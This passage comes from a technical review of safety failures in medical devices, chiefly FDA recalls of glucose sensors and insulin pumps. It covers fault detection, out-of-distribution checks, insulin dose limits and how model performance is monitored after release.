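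Only 15 reports describe wrong data reaching the device, such as blurred or cut-off images and suspect blood oxygen readings. Another 11 describe wrong settings, entries or positioning, bringing the count to 26, or about 10% of all reports. The share of reports that describe an algorithm working from false information is better estimated at 10% than at 82%.

### Which problems harmed patients

Forty-three reports (16%) described harm. In more than half of these, the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a failed scan. Another 175 reports described a hazard that could have caused harm.

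Problems with how people used a device were rare but more likely to cause harm. Of the 18 reports in the table's last two rows, 10 described harm (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems (13%). The ratio is

(10 / 18) / (33 / 248) ≈ 4.2

with an uncertainty range of 2.5 to 7. Device problems still caused most of the harm, because there were so many more of them.

Differences in reporting may exaggerate this ratio. Manufacturers have to report a malfunction that could injure someone even if it didn't, but a user's mistake that harms nobody may never reach the database. If 20 harmless mistakes went unreported, counting them would lower the share of use problems that caused harm from 56% to 26%, and the ratio to about 2.

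In several cases, the device may have worked correctly with the information it received:

- **Ultrasound.** A user replaced the manufacturer's imaging settings with their own, and the scan did not show that a heart valve was leaking. The patient later died, but nobody could determine how much the delay in treatment contributed.
- **Mammography.** Someone entered incorrect data during a biopsy, which put the markers in the wrong place. A surgeon had to remove them.
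- **Radiotherapy.** Staff defined a calibration curve as the wrong kind of density, much like a wrong-unit error, and seven patients received too much radiation.
- **Insulin dosing.** A clinician gave the insulin that a program had recommended but not the carbohydrate that went with it, and the patient developed hypoglycemia.

In another radiotherapy case, a rare event, the COVID-19 pandemic, contributed to the error by changing how people worked. A user planning a treatment at home on a small laptop screen accidentally moved the target area. A later review missed the mistake, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The report describes no harm to the patient.

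A consumer heart monitor gave five people a result of "normal sinus rhythm" while they were having a heart attack. The monitor checks the heart's rhythm, which can stay normal during a heart attack, so the result may have been correct. One person thought the result meant nothing was wrong and delayed seeking care.

### What the reports cannot establish

The reports describe only what somebody noticed. Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports. They had an interest in how the cause was described, and some blamed the user. The researchers could not examine the devices or check the accounts independently. One of the two deaths was reported in an anonymous complaint that a hospital's insulin dosing software lowered glucose too aggressively. The complaint gave no details of specific cases, and the manufacturer could not confirm them.

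Even when the output is clearly wrong, it may not be clear which part of the software failed. One product uses a CT scan to estimate the ratio of the blood pressure beyond a narrowing in an artery to the pressure before it. A ratio of 0.80 or lower usually counts as a significant narrowing. For a patient who had had a heart attack, the product first gave 0.83 for one artery and 0.92 for another. A second analysis gave a ratio below 0.50 for the first artery and 0.74 for the second. The product uses deep learning to trace the arteries and a physics model to calculate the pressures, and the error could have come from either part or from the scan.

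The number of reports also does not show how often a problem occurs, because

number of reports = number of uses × events per use × share of events reported

MAUDE contains neither the number of times a device was used nor the share of events reported, so report counts alone can't show how often events occur. If a device has 50 reports after 100,000 uses, an event occurs once in 1,000 uses if people report half of all events, but once in 20 if they report 1%. A single report can also cover several patients, as with the seven who received too much radiation.

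Failures caused by distribution shift are probably among the least likely to be reported. Staff notice when part of a mammography machine breaks off, but if a model misses a cancer because the patient is unlike its training cases, the result may look like an ordinary difficult diagnosis. The Munich researchers had to compare predictions with later deaths to discover that their surgical risk models had become less accurate. The low share of algorithm errors among the reports (25 of 266) is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

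### False low readings from a glucose sensor

Recalls usually identify the fault more precisely than individual reports do. The FDA classifies recalls by how serious the harm could be, not by how many devices are involved. Class I covers devices that may cause serious injury or death, and Class II covers those that may cause temporary or medically reversible harm.

Wrong glucose readings led to one of the largest recent recalls of diabetes devices. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. The company traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. Abbott estimated that about half of these had already expired or been used.

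Abbott had received 736 reports of severe events worldwide, 57 of them from the United States, and reports of seven deaths, all in other countries. The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* later reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths "since Jan. 7". These are probably running totals up to January 7, 2026, because Abbott had already counted seven deaths in November. Abbott describes the events as only "potentially associated" with the fault.

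A person who trusts a falsely low glucose reading may eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin they need. An automated insulin delivery (AID) system may respond to the same reading by suspending insulin. Mitra and colleagues list the Libre 3 Plus as the sensor for one such system, Twiist. But neither Abbott nor the hospital association reports how many of the injured people used an AID system, so the figures do not show how much harm automatic dosing caused.

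The reports do not show the sensors' failure rate either. Dividing 1.5 million expired or used US sensors by 57 reports gives about one report for every 26,000 sensors. But some of those sensors expired unworn, others from the same line worked properly, and some injuries probably went unreported. More than 90% of the reports came from outside the United States, but Abbott does not say how many affected sensors it sold there. The difference could be due to the number of sensors, how people used them or how readily they reported problems.

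### A wrong trend across a gap in the data

In the next case, the error arose after the readings reached the pump. Version 7.9 of the software for two Tandem pumps, the t:slim X2 and the Mobi, could miscalculate the glucose trend when the pump lost contact with its sensor. The fault appeared if the reading just before or just after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025).

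That record covers 63 pumps, and FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers another 85. Neither gives a number of injuries. With so few pumps involved, Tandem was able to phone every affected customer. It told them to turn off Control-IQ+, the automatic controller, and keep using the insulin rates already programmed into the pump.

FDA gives the cause only as "Software Design Change", but the threshold of 255 suggests one possible mechanism. The largest whole number that fits in eight bits of computer memory is 255, and counting may start again from zero above that. A reading of 270 would then become 270 − 256 = 14. The FDA records do not confirm this conjecture.

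Suppose a reading of 250 comes before a 20-minute gap and a reading of 270 comes after it. The true trend is a rise of 1 mg/dL per minute. If the software stores 270 as 14, the calculated trend is

(14 − 250) / 20 = −11.8 mg/dL per minute

and the controller would reduce insulin for someone whose glucose is high and rising. If the two readings come in the opposite order, glucose appears to rise by 11.8 mg/dL per minute, and the controller could give too much. The conjecture would therefore explain why the fault could cause errors in both directions, but so would many other programming mistakes.

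Lost connections and readings above 255 are not unusual for pump users, but the fault appeared only when the two occurred together. A test of each condition separately could have missed it.

### Faults between the sensor and the controller

Two recalls involved pumps paired with the Dexcom G7 sensor. The page *t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology, Control-IQ+ technology* reproduces FDA record Z-0232-2026, which concerns versions 7.9.0.1 and 7.10.1 of Tandem's software. When used with a G7, these versions could give an unexpected automatic correction bolus and cause hypoglycemia. The recall covers 122,958 units, but FDA put it in Class II, a less serious category than it used for the 148 pumps with the gap fault.

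The record does not include the trigger for the extra dose or the number of injuries. The sensor may have sent a false value, or the pump may have misinterpreted a correct one. The affected products include older versions of the user guide, so Tandem probably revised its instructions as part of the correction.

The second recall concerns Beta Bionics' iLet pump. With software versions 1.4.2 and 1.4.3, readings from a G7 could arrive late, and the pump then switched to dosing without the CGM. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) explains that in this state the pump gave only basal insulin and the meal doses that the user requested. It did not correct high glucose or reduce insulin for low glucose unless the user entered blood glucose measurements.

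This matters especially for the iLet because its users normally leave corrections to the pump. The pump would not add insulin if glucose rose to 300 mg/dL overnight, and it would continue basal insulin if glucose fell to 60. FDA lists severe high glucose, ketoacidosis and severe hypoglycemia as possible results. The recall covers 1,080 pumps, and the record includes no count of people harmed. FDA gives the cause as "Software change control", which suggests the fault arose from an earlier change to the software. Beta Bionics told users to install version 1.4.4 or later.

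### Missing warnings

A device can detect a problem and still fail to warn the user. When the electronics of a Dexcom G7 or ONE+ sensor failed, the sensor sent an error message to the user's phone, but older versions of the app did not show a "Sensor Failed" alert. Instead, the app ended the session, stopped showing glucose values and displayed a screen for starting a new sensor.

A user who looked at the phone could see that something had changed, but a sleeping user would get no alert. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* warns that users could go for long periods without glucose data or alarms and not realize it. FDA considered this a Class I recall even though nobody had reported an injury or death.

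The number of people affected is uncertain. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2025) lists 907,842 products in commerce. That record is for the smartwatch app, but its distribution list also includes the phone apps, so it is unclear which apps the number covers. Dexcom required users to update and blocked the old versions after August 20, 2025.

A hardware fault can have the same effect. The American College of Physicians' *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) describes another Class I recall, of separate Dexcom receivers whose speakers could fail to sound an alert when glucose was dangerously high or low.

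### Pumps that stopped when they should not have

The largest number of injuries in these recalls involved the Tandem Mobi insulin pump. Some of these pumps raised an alarm for an occlusion, a blockage that prevents insulin from reaching the body, when insulin could flow normally. They then suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery.

By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with these false alarms, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), an account of FDA's announcement. The announcement does not give the number of pumps. Tandem asked some customers to stop using their pumps and sent new instructions to the rest. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which copies FDA entries automatically, also lists the recall as Class I.

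A single false alarm probably does little harm if the user responds promptly, because insulin delivery is interrupted only briefly. Repeated alarms or a slow response are more dangerous because they leave the user without insulin for longer. A user who has learned that most alarms are false may also respond more slowly to a real blockage.

An earlier Mobi fault involved the small motor that vibrates the pump during an alert, which plays no part in delivering insulin. The software checks this motor by measuring its electric current. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the Mobi explains that the software could wrongly detect a motor failure. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the CGM and the phone app, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*.

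The fault affected more than 17,700 pumps, and by early November 2025 Tandem had received four reports of serious injury and none of death. In this case the vibration motor worked, but the user lost both the insulin and the glucose readings. The motor matters because a user may not notice a silent alarm without it.

A real fault in a minor part had a similar effect in the t:slim X2. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes faulty speaker wiring that could make the pump stop delivering insulin. The American College of Physicians reports 700 adverse events and 59 injuries. The 700 events include any confirmed high glucose level, so the total depends heavily on what the company counts.

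### Was a learned model involved?

The table lists the main recalls. "Not given" means that the recall documents give no number, but people may still have been harmed.

| Device | What was wrong | What the device did | Number affected | Reported harm | Learned model documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott Libre 3 and 3 Plus | Manufacturing fault | Gave false low readings | About 3 million sensors in the US | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths | No |
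| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi, version 7.9 | Wrong trend beside a data gap | Could give too much or too little insulin | 63 and 85 pumps | Not given | No |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi with Dexcom G7 | Software defect | Could give an unexpected correction bolus | 122,958 units | Not given | No |
| Beta Bionics iLet with Dexcom G7 | Delayed readings | Switched to dosing without the CGM | 1,080 pumps | Not given | No; the type of algorithm is not public |
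| Dexcom G7 and ONE+ apps | Missing "Sensor Failed" alert | Stopped showing glucose without an alert | 907,842 in one FDA record | None reported | No |
| Tandem Mobi | False blockage alarms | Suspended insulin | Not given | 1,248 serious injuries, no deaths | No |
| Tandem Mobi | False vibration motor failure | Stopped insulin and CGM data | More than 17,700 pumps | 4 serious injuries, no deaths | No |
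| Tandem t:slim X2 | Faulty speaker wiring | Stopped insulin | Not given | 59 injuries | No |

None of these recall documents mentions a learned model. Mitra and colleagues state that the AID systems on the market in 2025 did not use machine learning, although some used model-predictive control and might add machine learning later. They do not give evidence for each product. They also listed 15 other medical devices that do use machine learning, but had to guess the type of algorithm in at least seven.

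The available evidence therefore points to sensor faults, wiring faults and ordinary software errors. These products may contain learned components, but the evidence gives no reason to blame them for the injuries. The cases are still relevant to learned controllers, which would depend on the same sensors and connections.

Some other recalls had even more ordinary causes, which tests using only English would not reveal. Recall Atlas lists one, affecting users in Israel, for a Tandem phone app that failed to pair properly with the pump and displayed information incorrectly when the phone used a right-to-left language. Another concerned a Czech user guide that wrongly told users to check that the infusion set was connected to the body.

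Tandem appears often in these examples, but that does not show that its pumps are less safe than other companies' pumps. A company with more users tends to receive more reports, and one that investigates faults thoroughly may issue more recalls.

The recalls also show that stopping insulin can injure people. The three recalls in which Tandem pumps stopped delivering insulin account for about 1,300 reported injuries, while the records on wrong automatic doses include no injury counts. This does not prove that stopping is more dangerous, because a pump that stops usually sounds an alarm, so users can easily connect it with an injury. Low glucose from an unnecessary dose may look like the episodes that people with diabetes have anyway. In all three recalls, the pump stopped while the wearer still needed insulin, in two because of a fault that did not exist and in the third because of a speaker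 problem.

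## How can a device recognize bad data and respond safely?

In two of the recalls, Tandem pumps stopped delivering insulin because their software wrongly detected a fault. Fault checks can therefore cause harm by raising false alarms as well as by missing real faults. Engineers usually place several checks between the sensor and the dose, starting with the simplest. They also limit the dose in case a bad reading passes every check.

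### Range, rate of change and time

A range check rejects any value outside fixed limits. For example, a controller might accept only glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL. If software mistakes mmol/L for mg/dL, almost any reading will fail the check, because even a dangerously high 30 mmol/L will be read as 30 mg/dL. Unit errors are therefore easier to catch in glucose than in lactate, where the wrong number can look believable.

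A rate-of-change check compares consecutive readings. With a limit of 5 mg/dL per minute, a jump from 170 to 300 in five minutes fails, because it implies a rise of 26 mg/dL per minute. The check may also catch the start of a false low caused by someone lying on the sensor. But once the reading settles at a false level, it passes the check again, so the software needs a separate rule for when to accept the sensor's readings again after a jump.

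A device can detect missing, late or repeated readings by checking their timestamps. Otherwise, a gap can distort the calculated trend. If glucose rises from 150 to 180 mg/dL across a 20-minute gap, the slope is 1.5 mg/dL per minute, but software that assumes the usual five-minute interval calculates 6. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* recommends that a controller tolerate a few missing values but stop calculating doses after about 10–20 minutes without data.

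A sensor stuck at 200 mg/dL passes all of these checks if its readings keep arriving on time. Engineers can limit how long readings may stay identical, but glucose is sometimes almost steady at night, so the limit can't be very short. With a one-hour limit, the controller in the earlier example gives 1.08 units of insulin before the check detects the fault, enough to take a person from 120 mg/dL toward 66 mg/dL.

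### A second sensor or a finger-stick test

A second measurement can expose a false value that looks normal. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* gives the example of a patient who wears two CGMs in different places. The software flags any difference of more than 20 mg/dL between their readings. If the patient lies on one sensor, the other probably keeps working. However, the difference alone does not show which sensor is wrong.

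A fixed limit of 20 mg/dL on the difference between two sensors would be too strict at high glucose. At 200 mg/dL, a sensor with an average error of 10% is typically off by 20 mg/dL. If two such sensors have independent, bell-shaped errors, their readings differ by 28 mg/dL on average, and the difference exceeds the limit more than half the time even when both sensors are working normally.

*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* found no agreement on whether an automated system needs two sensors. A second sensor would cover the hours after the first is replaced, when the new one is still inaccurate. Averaging two sensors reduces large errors, but a bad reading still affects the result. If one sensor correctly reads 120 and the other is stuck at 200, the controller receives 160. Two sensors of the same type can also share a fault. The drug hydroxyurea, for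 example, could make both read too high.

A finger-stick test can disagree with a working CGM because the sensor's readings lag behind blood glucose. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* puts this lag at about 5–15 minutes. If blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute and the lag is 10 minutes, a sensor with no other error reads 20 mg/dL higher than the finger-stick test. The comparison is therefore a better check of the sensor when glucose is steady.

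The finger-stick test can be wrong too. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* advises a second or third test when the first disagrees with the sensor, so that software can discard an outlier before recalibrating the sensor. Repeating the test won't help if every drop comes from a finger with fruit juice on it, because the sugar in the juice can raise every reading.

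### Comparing each reading with a forecast

Software can also check a sensor without any extra hardware. It forecasts what the sensor should read, using a model of how food and insulin affect the body, and calculates the residual:

residual = actual reading − predicted reading

An alarm sounds when the residual is larger than a threshold in either direction.

In the example of the sensor stuck at 200 mg/dL, the controller's doses should lower glucose by 14 mg/dL after one hour and by a total of 34 mg/dL after two. The model therefore predicts 166 mg/dL after two hours, but the sensor still reads 200 mg/dL, so the residual is 34 mg/dL.

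Suppose the residuals of a healthy system are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, which is optimistic for a two-hour forecast. A threshold of 26 mg/dL would then give a false alarm on about 1% of readings, and a threshold of 33 mg/dL on about 0.1%. In this example, the higher threshold delays detection by about 20 minutes, to almost two hours after the fault began. By then the controller has given 1.68 units of insulin.

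A shorter forecast would not solve the problem. Over five minutes, the expected fall is less than 2 mg/dL, which is much smaller than ordinary sensor noise. A model that restarts from each new reading can therefore follow a stuck or slowly drifting sensor without producing a large residual.

*Real-Time Model-Based Fault Detection of Continuous Glucose Sensor Measurements* (2016) tested a more elaborate version on data from 51 people. It combined a physiological model with a Kalman filter, which averages each forecast with the new reading, weighted by their usual reliability. Statistical methods fitted to data then checked for abnormal patterns and classified the fault. The system detected 155 of 184 sensor failures (84%), in 2.8 minutes on average.

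Some systems also replace the readings they reject. *Failure Detection in Sensors via Variational Autoencoders and Image-Based Feature Representation* describes a system, tested on 896 hours of CGM data, that used neural networks to classify faults and replaced bad values with model estimates. Such estimates keep the controller running, but they are only forecasts and become less reliable the longer the sensor is not working.

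A large residual also does not identify its cause. Glucose that stays high despite insulin could mean a stuck sensor, an unreported snack, an infection or a leaking infusion set. The right responses conflict, because a person with a stuck sensor may need less insulin, while someone with a leaking set needs a new set and probably more insulin.

A system that misidentifies the cause of a fault can fail to correct it, as *DiabAgent* (2026) shows in a simulation. An AI agent controlled the glucose of a simulated adolescent with a drifting sensor and a recurring leak at the infusion site. The agent found the sensor error through meter checks, but repeatedly attributed the weak effect of insulin to unreported food or changing insulin needs. It changed the infusion set after 13 hours, which raised effective delivery from 15% to 100%. The leak returned twice, but the agent never changed the set again,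 although it requested 60 boluses during the episode. OpenAPS, an open-source controller, scored better in the same simulated conditions.

*Subcutaneous sensor-augmented insulin pump therapy in a 510-g preterm infant with hyperglycemia* describes how clinicians caught a similar fault. The infant's glucose rose from 237 to 290 mg/dL even though they kept increasing the insulin. They suspected a blocked infusion set, and replacing the catheter confirmed it.

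### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside a system's intended conditions of use from inputs within those conditions but rare in training. For an insulin pump, data from a user on dialysis might be the first kind, and data from an approved user with an unusually severe infection might be the second.

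One approach measures the distance between a new input and the average training case. For two inputs, a simple score is

d = √[((x₁ − m₁) / s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂) / s₂)²]

where x₁ and x₂ are the new values, m₁ and m₂ are their training averages, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. (A common refinement, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for inputs that tend to rise and fall together.)

Suppose the training readings average 150 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 50, and the change over five minutes averages zero with a standard deviation of 5. The device rejects any input with a score above 3.

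| Reading | Change in 5 minutes | True situation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | Sensor is stuck; glucose is 120 | 1.0 | Accepted |
| 380 | +10 | Sensor is correct; user has an infection | 5.0 | Rejected |

The check accepts the false reading because 200 mg/dL is an ordinary value, and rejects the correct one because the patient is in an unusual state, which is also why they need treatment. With a target of 110 mg/dL and the usual correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, the patient needs 5.4 units of insulin, and probably more because of the infection. A device that rejected the reading and went back to background insulin would give no correction dose.

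The other approach uses the model's uncertainty. Developers can train five forecasting models on slightly different samples of the data and flag an input when the forecasts differ widely. For a reading of 380 that is rising, the forecasts might range from 340 to 455, because each model had few similar cases to learn from. For the false 200, they might all fall between 196 and 203, because the training data included many steady readings of 200 and nothing in the input indicates that this one is false.

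*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) uses forecast uncertainty to check each dose from a learned insulin controller. It relies on a conformal test, which generally uses past errors to set a margin around each forecast. For example, if 95% of past forecasts were at most 40 mg/dL too high, the test lowers a forecast of 130 mg/dL to 90 and allows the dose because 90 is above a safety limit of 70. The margin is reliable only while new errors resemble past ones. If the sensor reads 80 mg/dL too high, the same dose could pass the test even though true glucose may be heading toward 50.

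*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes another experimental controller, in which a language model produces a dose, an explanation and an assessment of its uncertainty. A separate program looks for contradictions, such as a large bolus next to the words "glucose is falling rapidly". If it finds one, the system switches to low-risk basal insulin and alerts a person. This check can catch some of the model's mistakes, but it would probably miss a false high reading, because the explanation and the dose would agree with each other.

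### How well do fault detectors perform?

Many studies try to detect infusion-site failures because the pump's own alarm often misses them. In a 2025 T1D Exchange survey of 248 adults, up to 89% of pump users reported an unexplained glucose level above 250 mg/dL. Of those who reported more than one, only about 3% had received an occlusion alarm. Not all unexplained highs come from failed infusion sites, so these figures do not measure the alarm's sensitivity.

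The detector in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* compares the last hour with the last 24 hours. It raises an alarm if glucose is above its daily average and rising while estimated active insulin is at least 40% above its average. Engineers designed these rules by hand and tuned the thresholds on records from 20 patients with 62 infusion sets.

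The detector took a median of 262 minutes to detect a failure, by which time glucose was typically 289 mg/dL, but this was still before the patients noticed. In a different study, where patients received a drug that makes insulin act faster, the detector found only 44% of failures, so distribution shift can also make a detector less reliable.

*Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection Algorithms to Alert Patients Using Sensor Augmented Pump* (Meneghetti and Del Favero, 2022) tested machine-learning detectors on another set of records from 20 patients. The detectors looked for unusual patterns and did not need labeled examples of failures. In the best configuration, the alarm came about two hours before the patient replaced the infusion set. Because this configuration was the best of several, it may perform worse on new patients.

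*Real-time Detection of Infusion Site Failures in a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Howsmon, Baysal and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that ran during actual use of a model-predictive system. Clinicians contacted the 19 participants to confirm each suspected failure. *Supervised and Unsupervised Approaches for the Real-Time Detection of Undesired Insulin Suspension* (Idi, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results from an isolation forest adapted to each patient. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that separate from the rest after only a few splits.

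False lows caused by pressure on the sensor have proved harder to detect. *Regularized Denoising Method for Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Artifacts* (Idi, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2025) used the expected smoothness of glucose over time, and *Unsupervised Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Failures in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (Idi) used an isolation forest.

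| Source | Fault | Share detected | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* | Infusion-set failure | 72% | 0.28 |
| Meneghetti and Del Favero | Infusion-site failure | 75% (15 of 20) | 0.08 |
| Howsmon and colleagues | Infusion-site failure | 88% (22 of 25) | 0.22 |
| Idi and colleagues (2024) | Unwanted insulin suspension | 80% | 0.06 |
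| Idi and colleagues (2025) | Pressure on the sensor | 57% | 1.15 |
| Idi | Pressure on the sensor | 55% | 0.3 |

The two pressure studies analyzed complete recordings, so the software could use readings taken after each event. A pump has to respond before later readings show whether the signal will recover, which is probably harder. Both methods also did better on simulated patients than on real ones. The 2025 method gave 0.24 false alarms a day in simulation, about a fifth of its rate with real sensors.

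Researchers usually don't know exactly when a real infusion site failed, so it is hard to measure how long an algorithm took to detect the failure. The University of Padova's *Assessing Detection Algorithms for Insulin Pump Malfunctions in Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial in which staff would suspend insulin delivery to 20 supervised people, so they would know exactly when each simulated failure began.

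### How many false alarms are too many?

At 288 readings a day, even a small error rate per reading can produce many false alarms:

288 × 1% = 2.88 a day

288 × 0.1% = 0.288 a day, or one every three and a half days

At a rate of 1%, the wearer can expect about one false alarm in every eight hours of sleep. Requiring two suspect readings in a row would cut this to one false alarm every 35 days if errors were independent, but sensor errors tend to persist, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the second reading would also delay every true alarm by five minutes.

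Whether users take an alarm seriously also depends on how often the fault occurs. *Detection of insulin infusion site failure* describes a survey by Hughes (2023) in which 41% of pump users reported at least one infusion-site failure a month. For a user with exactly one failure in 30 days, a detector with 72% sensitivity and 0.28 false alarms a day would give on average 0.72 true alarms and 8.4 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. At 75% sensitivity and 0.08 false alarms a day, the share would rise to 24%. It would be lower for most people in the survey, who reported fewer failures.

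A user who has changed several working infusion sets may start to ignore the alarm. But some false alarms are still useful. In *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, 80% of the false alarms with meal information came within two hours of a meal, and median glucose at a false alarm was 292 mg/dL. The infusion set was working, but many of these users had probably taken too little insulin for their food. In these cases, "glucose is high despite insulin" would be an accurate alert, unlike "infusion set failed".

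### What should the pump do after an alarm?

Once a device detects a fault, it can cap the dose, return to the preset basal rate, suspend insulin or ask the user for help. The table compares these responses for three sensor problems.

| Response | Sensor reads falsely high | Sensor reads falsely low | No reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the dose | Limits the overdose | Does not replace missing insulin | Still needs a rule for choosing the dose |
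| Return to preset basal | Stops further corrections, but earlier doses keep acting | Restores the background supply, but does not correct high glucose | Works if the preset rate suits the user's current needs |
| Suspend insulin | Offsets part of the overdose | Makes the shortage worse | May prevent a low, but risks ketoacidosis if it lasts |
| Ask the user | Works if the user wakes up and tests their blood | Same | Same |

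Suppose that after two hours, just before the third dose, the pump detects that the sensor is stuck at 200 mg/dL. True glucose is 86 mg/dL and falling toward 36. Returning to basal insulin prevents the third dose, but the person still needs sugar. Suspending basal insulin for two hours would eventually raise glucose by about 80 mg/dL, though perhaps too late to prevent low blood sugar.

If the sensor instead reads falsely low, suspension is the wrong response. In the earlier example, two hours without insulin raised glucose from 150 to 230 mg/dL. Another two hours would raise it to about 310 and increase the risk of ketoacidosis. A pump that detects only that its sensor is unreliable cannot distinguish between these situations.

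The usual compromise is to deliver basal insulin at a preset rate. According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues, 2025), all current closed-loop systems return to the user's preset rate if automation fails. Some first switch to a restricted automatic mode. But the preset rate is hard to get right. If it is 0.8 units an hour and the person needs 20% less, the pump delivers about 1.3 units too many over eight hours, enough to lower glucose by 64 mg/dL. Someone who relies on automation for months may not notice that the preset rate is out of date.

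The device can get new information by asking the user, but a sleeping user may not respond. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* recommends that the device show clearly whether automatic control is running and let the user see how much insulin it has delivered. Without the delivery history, a user who finds that their glucose is high might inject a full correction dose on top of insulin that is still acting.

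### Limits that do not depend on detection

A hard limit restricts the total amount of insulin whether or not the software detects a fault. Suppose a separate part of the pump allows no more than one unit of automatic correction insulin in any four-hour period. With the sensor stuck at 200 mg/dL, the person's glucose would fall toward 70 mg/dL instead of 12. The limit works because it uses only the pump's record of delivered insulin, which a false glucose reading cannot change. However, it mainly delays the harm, because the pump can give another unit if the sensor is still stuck four hours later.

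The limit also delays treatment when a high reading is correct. A person at 300 mg/dL with a target of 110 needs 3.8 units. At one unit every four hours, the pump would take 12 hours to deliver them, unless the user gave a manual dose. A higher limit treats real highs faster but allows a larger overdose.

Such a limit has to be separate from a learned controller, because a controller that behaves safely in training may not do so afterwards. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested learned insulin controllers whose training included safety constraints. Most kept glucose in range more than 80% of the time for the patient they were trained on. For unseen patients, all the controllers that had done well in training kept glucose in range less of the time and had higher risk scores.

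In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built a system that limits how much insulin a neural network can deliver, and seven people used it. They wrote that no existing automated insulin delivery (AID) system used deep neural networks. Every five minutes, the network and a simple PID controller each calculate an insulin rate. The software adds up the differences over the past three hours and lets the network's total exceed the PID controller's by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, which is 2.4 units at a background rate of 0.8 units an hour.

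This limit protects against a bad model much better than against a bad sensor. Both controllers use the same CGM, so a false reading of 200 would also raise the PID dose, and the limit would rise with it. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that no one has tampered with the sensor. They add a check that, much like a residual, compares expected with observed glucose. If that check failed, a fixed limit on total insulin would still apply.

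An upper limit on insulin delivery does not protect a person whose sensor reads falsely low. The pump also needs a limit on the total time it can withhold insulin over several hours, so that repeated short suspensions count toward it. The drawback is that the pump will sometimes restart insulin while the wearer's glucose really is low.

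## How is a decline in performance noticed and corrected after release?

A device's internal checks examine one patient's data at a time. A model that has become slightly less accurate can pass all of them, because the decline appears only when somebody compares results across many patients. A nurse who sees the model miss one case of sepsis cannot tell whether it now misses more cases than it used to.

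Few manufacturers seem to have planned for this comparison. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites a 2021 review in which 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. The share may have risen since.

### What a monitoring team can track

A hospital or manufacturer can track a model's inputs, the share of missing values, the calculated risks and the number of alerts. If it also learns what happened to the patients, it can check accuracy and calibration.

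*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Mayo Clinic team monitors a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. Every Monday and Thursday, a team member spends five to ten minutes comparing data from the last two weeks with the training data. The team also checks how often the model ran, because a day with no runs may mean the data supply has failed.

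These checks showed a gradual fall in the number of troponin tests. The laboratory had adopted a new code for the test, which the model's software did not recognize. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input, without retraining the model. Many of the other faults were ordinary computer problems, such as a delayed database update or an expired security certificate.

The team never tracked outcomes, because that required a separate data connection and other work took priority. Without outcome data, the team could see that the calculated risks had changed but could not tell whether they were still accurate.

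Investigating a change in performance requires a record of the model's inputs and outputs. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard record for each use of a model, including the software version, the inputs, the output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. They tested it in four deployments in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that keeps similar records for imaging models.

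### Measuring a change in the data

To compare two periods, a team needs a number for how much the data have changed. One option is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) use in *dashi*, their software for analyzing distribution shift. Let P and Q be the shares of patients in each category in the two periods, and let M be the average of P and Q. Then

distance = √[½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)], where D(P, M) = Σ p × log₂(p / m)

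and p and m are the shares of one category in P and M. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

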